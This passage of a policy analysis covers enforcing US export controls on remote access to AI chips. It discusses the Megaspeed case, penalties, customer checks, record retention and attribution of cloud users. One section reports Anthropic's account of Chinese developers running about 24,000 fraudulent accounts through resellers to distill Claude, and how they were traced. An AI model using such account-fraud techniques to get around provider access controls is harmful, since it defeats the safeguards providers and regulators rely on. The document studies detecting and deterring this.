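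The most serious claims have not been tested in court. On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that he ordered servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, used his companies to conceal this, and helped ship the servers to China. They also allege that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Selling remote access could have been legal at the time, but shipping the servers to China without a license would have been illegal.

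Press reports raise doubts about how well the early measures worked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg used Malaysian trade records to find that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Nvidia says Commerce later allowed it to send parts and replacements, but these seem unlikely to account for so many chips. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If these reports are right, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not keep new chips from reaching Megaspeed, at least for some months.

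Accounts of the American investigation also conflict. The New York Times reported that Commerce's inquiry into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, the Commerce and Justice departments issued a statement to correct what they called inaccurate information, describing an orderly transfer to the Justice Department. Even a false belief that a supplier can stall an investigation would weaken deterrence, because other providers act on what they think will happen to them.

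If the allegations are true, Megaspeed fails Kraakman's test of reliability. A provider that mainly serves restricted buyers would lose most of its income by refusing them, so complying with a duty to check customers would effectively mean closing down. A large cloud company would lose only a small share of its sales by refusing the same buyers. The threat of punishment therefore works best on the providers that were already least likely to serve restricted buyers.

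Other companies can still put pressure on such a provider. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant. Investigators also need suppliers to cooperate, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that it got little cooperation from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, despite asking US authorities for help several times from July 2025. When countries are slow to exchange evidence, punishment is less likely, however severe the law is.

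### American penalties and their use

Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial, up to a 2025 maximum of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The agency can also cut a company off from American exports, which might hurt a data center operator more than a fine because the operator could no longer get new chips or spare parts. Shao faces a combined maximum of 30 years on three conspiracy charges, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

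As a rough example, suppose a provider buys 758 H200s at $35,000 each, for about $26.5 million. The maximum civil penalty, at twice their value, would be about $53 million. Renting the chips out for a year at $3 per chip-hour would bring in about $20 million, of which $5 million would be profit if the margin were 25 percent. A 10 percent chance of the maximum penalty would then be enough to make the business unattractive. But if the provider had borrowed to buy the chips and had only $8 million that the government could take, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 62 percent to deter it.

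Penalties are often lower than the maximum, but some have been large. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over about $45 million in sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List. Some employees had known who the customer was and had used another name for it. The case is a warning to public companies because their employees' emails tend to contain records of such discussions.

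The joint statement on Megaspeed reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. It also reports that export penalties are 18 times their level under President Biden, but does not give the amounts. Most of the known cases involve moving hardware. In October, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The case that Shao joined began in March with three defendants accused of diverting servers (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

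American authorities do not appear to have publicly punished any provider simply for renting chips to a restricted buyer, probably mainly because BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its regulations. BIS warned in May 2025 that a license might be necessary if a supplier knew its chips would train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes, but this covered only part of the market. The November rule gives BIS a much broader basis for cases. The rule's disputed statements about earlier deployments add further risk, and Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to assess their exposure to enforcement promptly. The first cases against existing services under the new section will probably come after their grace period ends in February 2027.

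### The incentive not to ask

The November rule's "knowledge" standard covers willful avoidance of the facts, but a provider that never asked about ownership can still argue that it saw no warning signs. The government then has to prove what the provider suspected. A provider that asks and finds a Chinese parent company loses this defense because it clearly has knowledge.

In its older guidance, BIS left room for this argument. It told exporters not to "self-blind", but also that they had no general duty to verify what a customer told them unless there were warning signs. The November rule calls for "robust due diligence", which seems to set a higher standard for data centers. It is less clear whether BIS could penalize a data center for a careless check alone, without also showing that it had knowledge of a restricted customer.

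Suppose one applicant in 20 is a restricted buyer, each contract brings a profit of $5 million, and a check costs $20,000 and always identifies restricted buyers. A provider that skips the check keeps every contract. Investigators discover one in five of its restricted customers, and the provider faces a $30 million penalty if they can prove it deliberately avoided finding out. If they can prove this in 30 percent of the cases they discover, the expected penalty for each restricted customer is $1.8 million (0.2 × 0.3 × $30 million). This is well below the $5 million profit, so the provider can expect to earn more by skipping the check.

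If failing to check is itself an offense, investigators no longer have to prove what the provider suspected, so the expected penalty rises to $6 million even though the penalty itself and the number of discoveries stay the same. Refusing a restricted buyer then saves the provider $1 million on average, or $50,000 for each applicant it checks, which is more than the check costs. These invented figures show why a duty to check can deter better than a rule against knowingly serving the wrong customer.

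Such a duty also makes punishment more certain because inspectors can enforce it before anything goes wrong. They can check a sample of customer files for missing documents. This would catch providers that don't ask for them, but a provider that wants a restricted buyer's money can still collect convincing papers and choose to believe them. To catch this, inspectors would need to compare some of the files with outside evidence, such as the customer's payments or the chips it used.

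### Measuring decisions that leave no trace

Deterrence is hard to measure because deterred buyers leave no record, and a provider that quietly drops a market may never explain why. The usual enforcement figures do not solve this problem. Seventeen defendants could mean that the government is catching more smugglers, that there are more smugglers to catch, or both. There would be no prosecutions if the threat deterred everyone or if nobody enforced it.

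Researchers could measure some of the effects on providers by repeating the shell-company experiment. With legal permission, they could send test applications to data centers before and after a well-publicized penalty and record how many ask for proof of ownership. Including providers not subject to the rule would help separate the effect of the penalty from general changes in the market. The experiment would not measure how buyers react, and providers might treat a real $20 million order differently from an email inquiry.

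The markup that intermediaries charge restricted buyers may also indicate how likely they think they are to be caught. An intermediary that accepts $5 million to take such a customer, and would lose $50 million if caught, probably puts the chance of being caught at less than 10 percent. If the markup rises after a prosecution, intermediaries may have become more afraid. It could also rise because chips have become scarce, so researchers would need to compare it with the price that ordinary customers pay. Few people in this market will volunteer those prices, although court cases sometimes reveal them.

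The February deadline allows a simpler test. BIS could compare the number of license applications with the number of data centers that it believes were serving Chinese companies above the threshold in November. An operator that neither applies nor stops has evidently not been deterred. One that stops may have done so for fear of breaking the rule or because it lost its chip supplier, so BIS would have to ask why it stopped.

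## Records for identifying users later

Punishment depends on attribution, which usually takes three steps. Investigators first connect an activity, such as a cyberattack or the training of a model, to an account. They then connect the account to a person or company, and finally identify the firm or state that controls that person or company.

Any of these steps can fail. Suppose investigators trace 80 percent of activities to an account, 60 percent of those accounts to a real person or company, and half of those people and companies to whoever controls them. They would reach the controller in 24 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). Perfect identity checks would raise the 60 percent to 100, but that would increase the overall rate to only 40 percent.

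### Records for each step

Several organizations hold parts of the audit trail, the stored records on which attribution and enforcement rest.

| Step | Useful records | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Activity to account | Network addresses with times, type and number of chips, hours of use | The compute provider, and the victim if there was an attack |
| Account to person or company | Identity papers, payments, contact details, login addresses, device identifiers | The provider or its reseller, banks, and the user's internet company |
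| Person or company to controller | Ownership registers, contracts, source of funds, employment records, internal messages | Government registries, banks, the company itself and intelligence agencies |

A cyberattack often leaves a network address in the victim's logs. Cloud providers reassign these addresses among customers, so investigators also need the exact time of the attack to identify the user. A trained model carries no such address, so anyone tracing its origin has to find out which accounts used enough compute to train it in the months before its release.

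Login records show the IP address a customer connected from, and an internet service provider may be able to match it to a subscriber. But if the account was stolen, its records name the rightful owner instead of the person misusing it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud accounts, many of them dormant. If the user bought through a reseller, the cloud provider's records may name only the reseller. NSTAC notes that resellers may have more technical data on their customers than the provider does, but this helps only if they keep the data and hand it over.

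The last step depends mostly on records the provider doesn't hold. A provider can ask who owns a company, but it cannot see who instructs the company's engineers. Bank records can show where the money came from, and investigators already search banks' reports for such connections.

Investigators' access to records also depends on where the provider is based. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American providers must hand over records they control when they receive a valid legal order, even if the records are stored abroad. American investigators may be unable to get records from a foreign provider unless its government helps. Before restricting accounts from a country under Trump's 2021 order, the Commerce Department must consider whether the United States has a legal assistance treaty with that country and how successful American investigators have been in getting information about accounts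 there.

### What providers can see without reading customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what compute providers can learn about a customer without looking at its code or data. This early analysis was written while Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and it relies on providers' privacy policies and interviews with a few providers.

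Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details, login addresses, device identifiers and language settings. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly alter the billing records of which chips they rented and for how many hours, because the provider measures that itself. Providers also monitor power use, traffic between machines and, in some cases, how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise a job by changing how it runs, but Heim and colleagues expect this would usually slow it down. Providers normally don't see a customer's code, training data or training settings.

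The records that are hardest to fake therefore describe the job better than the person. They are most useful for connecting a model to an account, because the total compute an account used limits how much any one of its jobs could have used. For example, 758 H200s running continuously at top 8-bit speed for 90 days could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, so a customer with only that cluster could not have trained such a model there in that time. A provider with thousands of AI customers might narrow its candidates to a dozen this way.

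Usage patterns can also help show whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used measurements from the chips to distinguish AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Real customers would vary more, and some would try to hide what they were doing.

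Even an error rate of 5 percent would produce many false leads. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are relevant to investigators, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both the relevant and the irrelevant jobs. It would flag nine or ten relevant jobs and about 50 irrelevant ones, so only about one flagged job in six would be relevant. Investigators could use the flagged jobs as a shortlist, but a flag would be far too weak as evidence to support an accusation.

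### How long the records last

Heim and colleagues found that providers typically keep customer records "for as long as necessary" to meet legal requirements or their own business needs. Trump's order lists the records providers should keep but sets no retention period. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, apparently never finalized, would have required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used.

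The export regulations require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. This rule should preserve contracts and shipping papers for chips, but it is unclear whether it applies to a data center's login records. American banks must keep customers' identity details for five years after an account closes, so a bank may still have a user's details when the cloud provider no longer does.

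How long a provider keeps records matters because suspicion often comes late. Suppose a developer trains a model from January to March and releases it in June, and an investigation begins in December. If the provider deletes login records after 90 days, the last ones from the training run were gone around the end of June. If it keeps them for a year, they still cover the whole run. American investigators can order a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and renew the order for another 90, while they seek permission to see them. But this only works if they know which provider to ask and the records still exist.

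Longer retention has a privacy cost for honest customers, and it is most useful for the records that providers would otherwise delete first.

### What a false identity gives away

A person who opens an account under an invented name still has to supply an email address, a telephone number and a way to pay, and has to log in from somewhere. Someone who runs many accounts will often reuse some of these. If the same telephone number appears on two accounts, the provider has reason to think that one person controls both, even if both names are false. A mistake on one account, such as a login from the user's real office, can then help identify whoever controls them all.

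Payment records are especially useful for identifying who rented a large cluster. Large clusters cost too much to charge to stolen cards unnoticed, so the money has to come from a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet. A bank account may belong to another front company, but the bank will have made its own identity checks, and somebody had to put money into the account.

A match between two accounts is stronger evidence that they share an owner when such matches are rarer among unrelated accounts. If a provider compares one suspicious account with 10,000 others and expects one of them to have the same owner, the odds that any particular account is the right one are about 1 to 10,000 before the provider looks at the evidence.

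The provider then finds an account with the same unusual device settings. If 80 percent of accounts with the same owner match in this way, but only 0.4 percent of unrelated accounts do, the match is 200 times as likely when the owner is the same. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. The two accounts also log in from the same small network. If 50 percent of accounts with the same owner share a network in this way, and 1 percent of unrelated accounts do, the likelihood ratio for the network match is 50.

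If the two matches are independent, the provider can multiply the original odds by both ratios:

1/10,000 × 200 × 50 = 1

An account that matches on both device settings and network is as likely to belong to an innocent customer as to the suspect. Among 10,000 unrelated accounts, about 40 would match on device settings, and an average of 0.4 would match on the network as well. The suspect's real second account also has a 0.4 chance of matching on both (0.8 × 0.5).

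| Evidence so far | Odds of a shared owner | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Device match (ratio of 200) | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Device and network match, independent (200 × 50) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Device and network match, not independent (200 × 5) | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Device and network match, plus a third independent match with a ratio of 100 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Even odds are a good reason to ask for more documents or check payment records, but they do not justify a conviction. A provider that closed accounts on this evidence would be wrong half the time.

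A shared owner is less likely if the matches have a common cause. Suppose many customers use the same reseller, which sets up their devices and routes their logins through its own network. An unrelated account that matches on device settings might then have a 10 percent chance of also matching on the network, instead of 1 percent. This lowers the second ratio from 50 to 5 and the probability of a shared owner to about 9 percent.

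A third independent match, such as payments from the same bank account, could raise the probability to 99 percent. Investigators would then be fairly sure that one owner controls both accounts, but they might still not know who the owner is.

### Anthropic's tracing of fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic named three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, that it believed had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). They were practicing distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

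The average account made only about 670 exchanges, so many accounts would have looked unremarkable individually. In the DeepSeek campaign, which involved more than 150,000 exchanges, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It then used request metadata, the technical information attached to each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers. The metadata for Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's more than 13 million exchanges with the company's published product plans.

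If Anthropic is right, it completed all three steps of attribution even though the accounts were fraudulent. But the evidence is its own report, and it has not published the underlying records. It says it has "high confidence" in its conclusions and that other companies confirmed some of them. It also competes with the three developers and supports export controls on chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This supports the general claim but doesn't confirm who owned the 24,000 accounts Anthropic reported.

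Anthropic sells access to a model, so the case is only an analogy for compute. The analogy holds well for payments, logins and timing, which compute providers also record. It is weaker for content, because Anthropic could see the prompts and noticed the same kinds arriving tens of thousands of times, while a compute provider normally can't see such content. But a developer cannot easily divide a large training run among thousands of small accounts, so a compute provider has far fewer candidate accounts to examine.

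### Funnull and the cloud companies

Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment sites. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* announced sanctions on the company and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, in May 2025. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million, an average of over $150,000 each. The FBI linked more than 332,000 domain names to Funnull's platform, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions crypto scam facilitator that allegedly stole $200M from US victims*.

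Cloud companies had found many of the accounts before then, but were apparently slow to connect them. The security firm Silent Push described Funnull's use of Amazon and Microsoft servers in October 2024. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that when Silent Push looked again in January 2025, dozens of the same IP addresses were still in use. Amazon said it already knew about the addresses and had suspended every account it could connect to the activity. Silent Push researcher Zach Edwards was surprised that Amazon could have caught the activity more than 1,200 times without realizing that all the addresses led to one company.

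Amazon also told Krebs on Security that the accounts used fraudulent methods to get servers and never paid for them. Such fraud limits what investigators can learn from payments, since the payment record for an account opened with stolen card details leads to the card's owner. The problem is smaller for a large cluster, because a developer who needs one for months can't leave the bill unpaid for long.

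It is unclear whether cloud companies' customer records helped to identify Funnull. The U.S. Treasury does not mention such records, but it refers to spreadsheets Liu had about employees and their tasks, which included assigning domain names to criminals. Silent Push worked from outside, following the connections between websites and addresses. The case shows that investigators can name an operator that hides behind false accounts, but it is not evidence that identity checks make this easier.

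Ownership can also change. Funnull's network was called Anjie CDN before 2022, and its former owner later posted that another group had taken it over. An investigator who relied on ownership records from 2021 would have blamed the wrong people.

The scams continued after the sanctions. The wider criminal network, which Silent Push calls Triad Nexus, turned to front companies, large cloud providers and new targets, according to Security Boulevard's *Major Scam Network Triad Nexus Adapts Operations to Avoid U.S. Scrutiny* (2026). It also began blocking American investigators from its sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Triad Nexus Expands Global Fraud Operations Despite US Sanctions*. The government may have made the next investigation harder by naming the network.

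### Stored telephone and internet records in Germany

Better statistical evidence comes from telecommunications, where governments have made companies store records in case the police need them. A 2007 German law required telephone and internet companies to keep traffic data for six months. These data show who contacted whom and when, and which customer was using an internet address. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down on March 2, 2010, which let researchers study whether the police solved fewer crimes without it.

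Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues (2011) studied the question in *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, written at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg for Germany's Federal Office of Justice. They examined clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes that the police solve) from 1987 to 2010, compared Germany with Austria and Switzerland, and interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges.

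In the English version of its conclusions, the Max Planck Institute (2022) reports no change in clearance rates, including those for computer crime, that it could trace to the end of data retention. Clearance rates were no higher in 2008, when the stored data were generally available, than in the surrounding years. Switzerland had required retention for about ten years, but the institute found no sign that this had given it systematically higher clearance rates than Germany.

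The study could easily have missed a small benefit. *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, 2012) explains that a direct test was impossible and only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. If the police record 6 million crimes a year and stored data help them solve 6,000 more, the clearance rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

The investigators interviewed thought the data were indispensable. They complained most about internet crime, where companies kept address records so briefly that the police sometimes did not bother to ask for them. One compared the internet to road traffic without license plates. The federal police had cited murder and manslaughter cases to show the need for stored data, but the researchers checked these cases and concluded that the data could not have been decisive in any of them. Even when the police obtained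 traffic data, the data advanced only a fraction of investigations, and usually only in combination with other evidence.

A newer study of eleven EU countries, by the economist Wolfgang Maennig and a co-author, found a larger effect on crime. The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) reports that two years after retention began, property crime was 7 to 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, with no significant effect on violent crime. Police solved only a slightly larger share of crimes, so Maennig attributes most of the fall to criminals' fear of being caught.

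Neither study is a close match for cloud computing. Telephone and internet companies store data on nearly everyone, and the police can solve most crimes with witnesses or physical evidence. Misuse of a cloud account leaves less evidence of other kinds, so the provider's records may matter more in each case. German internet crime is the closest comparison, because an IP address is sometimes the only lead. But the subscriber behind that address usually gave the internet company a real name, whereas a restricted buyer hiding its identity would not.

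### The dispute over forensics

The US government's case for keeping records is based on the complaint in Trump's order that hackers move on and destroy evidence. But company representatives told NSTAC that identity checks had an "unproven ability" to help investigations after an attack.

The phrase comes from people who briefed the committee, and NSTAC did not adopt it as a finding. Its formal finding against identity checks was about prevention. On attribution, the committee wrote that identifying someone after an attack was more attainable than identifying them beforehand, though often slow and costly. "Unproven" was a fair description in 2023 and still is, because there are no data either way.

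Requiring providers to keep records would partly address the complaint about destroyed evidence. A hacker can wipe the files on a rented server but cannot delete the provider's own list of payments and logins. When the hacker moves on, investigators could compare those records with the records of the next account. They would still need legal permission at each provider, so they might remain several servers behind the hacker.

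The case for collecting identity papers is weaker. One official told NSTAC that the information investigators need varies from case to case, whereas identity checks are based on the assumption that certain items, such as a national identification number, are always valuable. In Anthropic's account, the useful evidence was payments, network addresses and request metadata, which a company can collect without asking for a passport. Identity papers could help more with a large compute contract, because investigators can question the directors named in them and use them to find registries and banks that hold further records.

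Researchers could help settle the dispute by reviewing closed investigations to find which record first led to the user, and whether the provider would have kept that record without know-your-customer checks. If most of the successful leads were ordinary billing and login data, a government could gain more by setting a minimum retention period than by asking customers for more documents.

### After investigators name the user

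Identifying a trained model's developer doesn't make it possible to recall the model. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign to train a model on Claude's outputs before the model came out, and MiniMax released it anyway. Anthropic could close the accounts, but it couldn't remove what the model had already learned.

Attribution is more useful while the developer still needs the provider. If investigators identify the developer as a restricted buyer two months into a six-month training run, the provider can cut off its access before most of the work is done. After the run, identifying the developer mainly helps to influence what it does next. The government can add it to the Entity List, prosecutors can charge people within their reach, and other providers can refuse its next order. If the model is available only as an online service, officials can also press its host to stop offering it,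 provided the host is in a country that will cooperate.

These measures could seriously hurt a developer that needs a larger cluster for its next model, but they would do much less to someone who already has the finished model and needs only a few chips to run it.

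## Where the purposes conflict

A provider that suspects a customer of being a front for a restricted buyer can close the account at once or keep it open and monitor it. Closing the account serves blocking, but keeping it open serves attribution because every login and payment gives investigators another chance to find out who controls the front company.

The risk of letting a buyer continue while investigators watch depends on the size of the cluster. If each month of watching gave investigators a 30 percent chance of identifying the controller, they would have about a 66 percent chance of doing so within three months (1 − 0.7³). In that time, a buyer with 758 H200s could perform about 12 percent of GPT-4's estimated training operations, while a buyer with 10,000 H200s could perform more than 150 percent. Investigators might accept the smaller amount of computation in order to identify the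 controller, but the larger amount would be much harder to justify.

Blocking conflicts less with attribution if the provider collects identity papers and bank details before it refuses an applicant. The provider then still has records of the applicant, though not the logins and usage data that are hardest to fake. A provider can also stall by asking for more documents or offering fewer chips, which delays the buyer and gives investigators more time.

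A data center that keeps serving a suspect in order to watch them takes a legal risk, because it may have "knowledge" under the November 2026 rule. Banks have a similar problem. Under Treasury guidance from 2007, US law enforcement agencies that want a bank to keep a suspicious account open should ask in writing, and the bank may decline. BIS could perhaps protect the data center by giving it a license.

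### Monitored access or a ban

A bill in Congress raised this choice on a national scale in 2023, when it proposed to stop American support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim thought such a ban would be hard to enforce and bad for American companies. They argued for monitored access more fully in a comment to BIS that December (Heim and Egan (2023), *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*).

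Under Heim and Egan's plan, American providers would refuse large amounts of compute only to organizations on the Entity List. Other Chinese customers could rent it after a customer check. The starting threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, which no model had yet reached. Heim and Egan expected American developers to build each new generation of models first, and President Biden's 2023 order required those developers to report their safety tests. Officials would therefore learn about a dangerous capability early and could quickly cut off more customers.

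Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much compute each region rented below the threshold. A sudden rise in China could mean developers were splitting up large jobs, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. A ban would end this source of intelligence and move demand to less regulated countries.

The government's main argument for the November rule is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted controls on remote access to match the existing limits on chip shipments. John Moolenaar was blunter, calling advanced American chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

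Neither statement addresses monitored access, but supporters of the rule have good answers. A provider usually cannot see what a customer is building, and the customer keeps the finished model. Many of the chips that Chinese companies rented were in foreign data centers, where American officials could neither monitor the usage nor stop it. When Trump revoked the Biden order, he also removed the reporting requirement that Heim and Egan relied on for early warning.

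Heim and Egan's argument also depended on the state of AI in 2023, when they wrote that existing models had not yet proved dangerous enough to justify strong restrictions. By October 2026, a freely downloadable Chinese model could turn published security fixes into working attacks. Heim and Egan always meant to widen the restrictions once such risks became significant, so their reasoning now supports tighter limits than they proposed.

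The strongest remaining argument on their side is that the United States may lose sight of Chinese labs' training. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks these labs may move training to China and use overseas data centers to run their finished models. American investigators would then have no provider to ask about the training. Customer checks also don't cover the restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis says have reached China, which total more than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly enough power for a million H100s.

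American agencies can sometimes still monitor a buyer who moves abroad. NSTAC noted that such a move would create difficulties for agencies that rely on domestic legal process and opportunities for those that collect intelligence overseas. An intelligence agency may be freer to spy on a data center abroad than on one in Virginia.

BIS could also combine the two approaches, because the November rule requires a license rather than banning the service. It could license a known Chinese customer on condition that the data center reports the customer's usage every month.

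### When providers report everyone

A provider that has to report high-risk customers, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, may protect itself by reporting everyone if the penalty for missing one is large enough. The economist Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how this can happen in banking. The model in Takáts's 2006 draft has four steps:

1. The bank pays to monitor a transaction and sees either a warning sign or none. The sign is informative but never certain.
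2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. A short report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report.
4. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a false alarm.

After monitoring a transaction, the bank files a report if

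qIF > c

where q is the chance that the transaction is money laundering, given what the bank saw, I is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. With a large enough F, this holds even for transactions that look innocent.

Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 large customers, of whom 50 are restricted buyers. Its check flags 90 percent of the restricted buyers and 10 percent of the others, or 45 restricted buyers and 95 lawful customers. Investigators have time to examine 100 of the customers the provider reports. If it reports only the 140 flagged customers, they will find about 32 restricted buyers. If it reports all 1,000, they will find about five, no better than picking customers at random.

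The next table shows what the provider would do if each check cost $20,000 and the government had a 10 percent chance of discovering an unreported restricted buyer. The provider cannot file a report without doing the check.

| Fine per unreported restricted buyer | If a report costs $2,000 | If a report costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Skips the checks | Skips the checks |
| $6 million | Reports everyone | Reports only customers with warning signs |
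| $10 million | Reports everyone | Reports everyone |

When a report costs $2,000, no fine produces useful reports. If the fine is below about $4.4 million, the provider prefers to risk it. Above that, the provider checks and reports everyone, because reporting costs less than risking the fine. If a report costs $5,000 instead, fines between about $4.6 million and $8.6 million produce useful reports. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and, where necessary, a fee for each report.

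Takáts concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate serious harm more intensively anyway, which already makes banks more likely to be caught. Becker's case for heavy fines does not apply in this model because Takáts treats banks as honest informants, not criminals.

Takáts found American data consistent with the model. In the decade before his draft, fines and reports increased while money-laundering prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. One well-known false alarm was about Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. The fall in prosecutions is weak evidence that banks were filing so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find, because prosecutors had other reasons to change their priorities after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

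Italian evidence suggests that pressure on banks need not have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding does not refute Takáts, because an inspection can improve a bank's monitoring while a large fine may only make the bank nervous. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still treated useless reporting as a crucial problem in designing anti-money-laundering rules.

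The model fits compute providers' incentives fairly well, but it fits the number of reports less well. Banks file millions of reports, whereas an agency could probably read every report on a few hundred large compute customers. A provider that knowingly serves restricted buyers can't be relied on to report honestly, so low fines would do little to deter it. The November rule does not appear to require reports on suspicious customers, so a provider that fears penalties is more likely to refuse lawful business than to send BIS too many reports.

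### Checks aimed only at foreigners

NSTAC wanted measures against abuse to cover both domestic and foreign users, because checking only foreigners gives them a reason to pose as Americans. If half of all restricted buyers pose as Americans, a perfect check on foreigners can block at most the other half. The impersonation may also damage the records, which will contain the stolen identities of real Americans. Investigators use nationality to decide which agency should take a case and which legal powers it has, so a false American identity can delay them from the start.

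A government still has reasons to check only foreigners. It avoids collecting identity documents from millions of citizens, and the emergency-powers law behind Trump's 2021 order covers foreign interests, so checking every American customer would probably require a new law. These reasons matter for ordinary cloud accounts, but for large clusters, checking everyone adds few customers and removes the advantage of posing as a domestic customer.

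The November rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even those with a local director who holds a genuine passport. This gives such subsidiaries a reason to hide their parent companies.

### How much to publish

Publishing a threshold helps with deterrence and lets companies know what rule they have to follow, but it also lets restricted buyers know how much they can rent without attracting attention.

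The $10,000 threshold for cash reports had the same weakness, so since 1996 American banks have also had to report anything "suspicious", a word that Takáts says officials left vague on purpose. Launderers cannot be sure what will trigger a report, and banks have to keep learning what laundering looks like. But the vagueness also gives banks another reason to report too much, because they do not know exactly which transactions they must report.

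Heim and Egan proposed keeping a public threshold but watching for customers just below it. Providers would share information about those customers, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. The providers could then spot a customer who split a job between them. BIS could do something similar for the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

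Publicizing a prosecution frightens other buyers, but the evidence can teach them which mistakes to avoid. The criminals behind Funnull seem to have adapted after the Treasury exposed it. Governments can publish the offense and the penalty without detailing how they found the account, but courts limit this secrecy because a defendant is entitled to challenge the evidence.

### What lawful customers pay

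Most customers are not restricted buyers, but they bear much of the burden of checks. NSTAC collected many of the objections on their behalf, though again without measurements.

A provider that stores copies of passports gives hackers more to steal, especially if customer checks enlarge the market for stolen identities. Someone living under an authoritarian government might avoid American servers altogether for fear that the security services at home would get their details.

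Allied governments may object too. European officials had protested for years about the CLOUD Act, and the European Union's highest court had struck down an earlier data-transfer agreement because of American surveillance. The European Commission approved a replacement only in July 2023. NSTAC's experts feared that Europeans would see identity checks on foreigners as another surveillance program. One of the experts said foreign customers of American banks complain less because banks elsewhere have to ask similar questions.

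The checks cost small providers a larger share of their revenue. A compliance team that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales, but 5 percent at one with $10 million. Providers may also refuse lawful customers by mistake, and NSTAC noted that companies have little legal protection if they do. In the example of 1,000 customers, refusing everyone with a warning sign would turn away 95 lawful customers to stop 45 restricted buyers.

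Some customers may leave for foreign companies. NSTAC reported a concern that Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection. The November rule reduces this risk by also covering foreign companies' data centers that use American chips, but it does not cover a Chinese cloud that runs on Chinese chips.

A scheme limited to large clusters would avoid most of the harm to privacy, because dissidents who run websites don't need computing power on the scale of 758 H200s. It would help small providers less, because some of them rent out large clusters.

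### Which data each purpose needs

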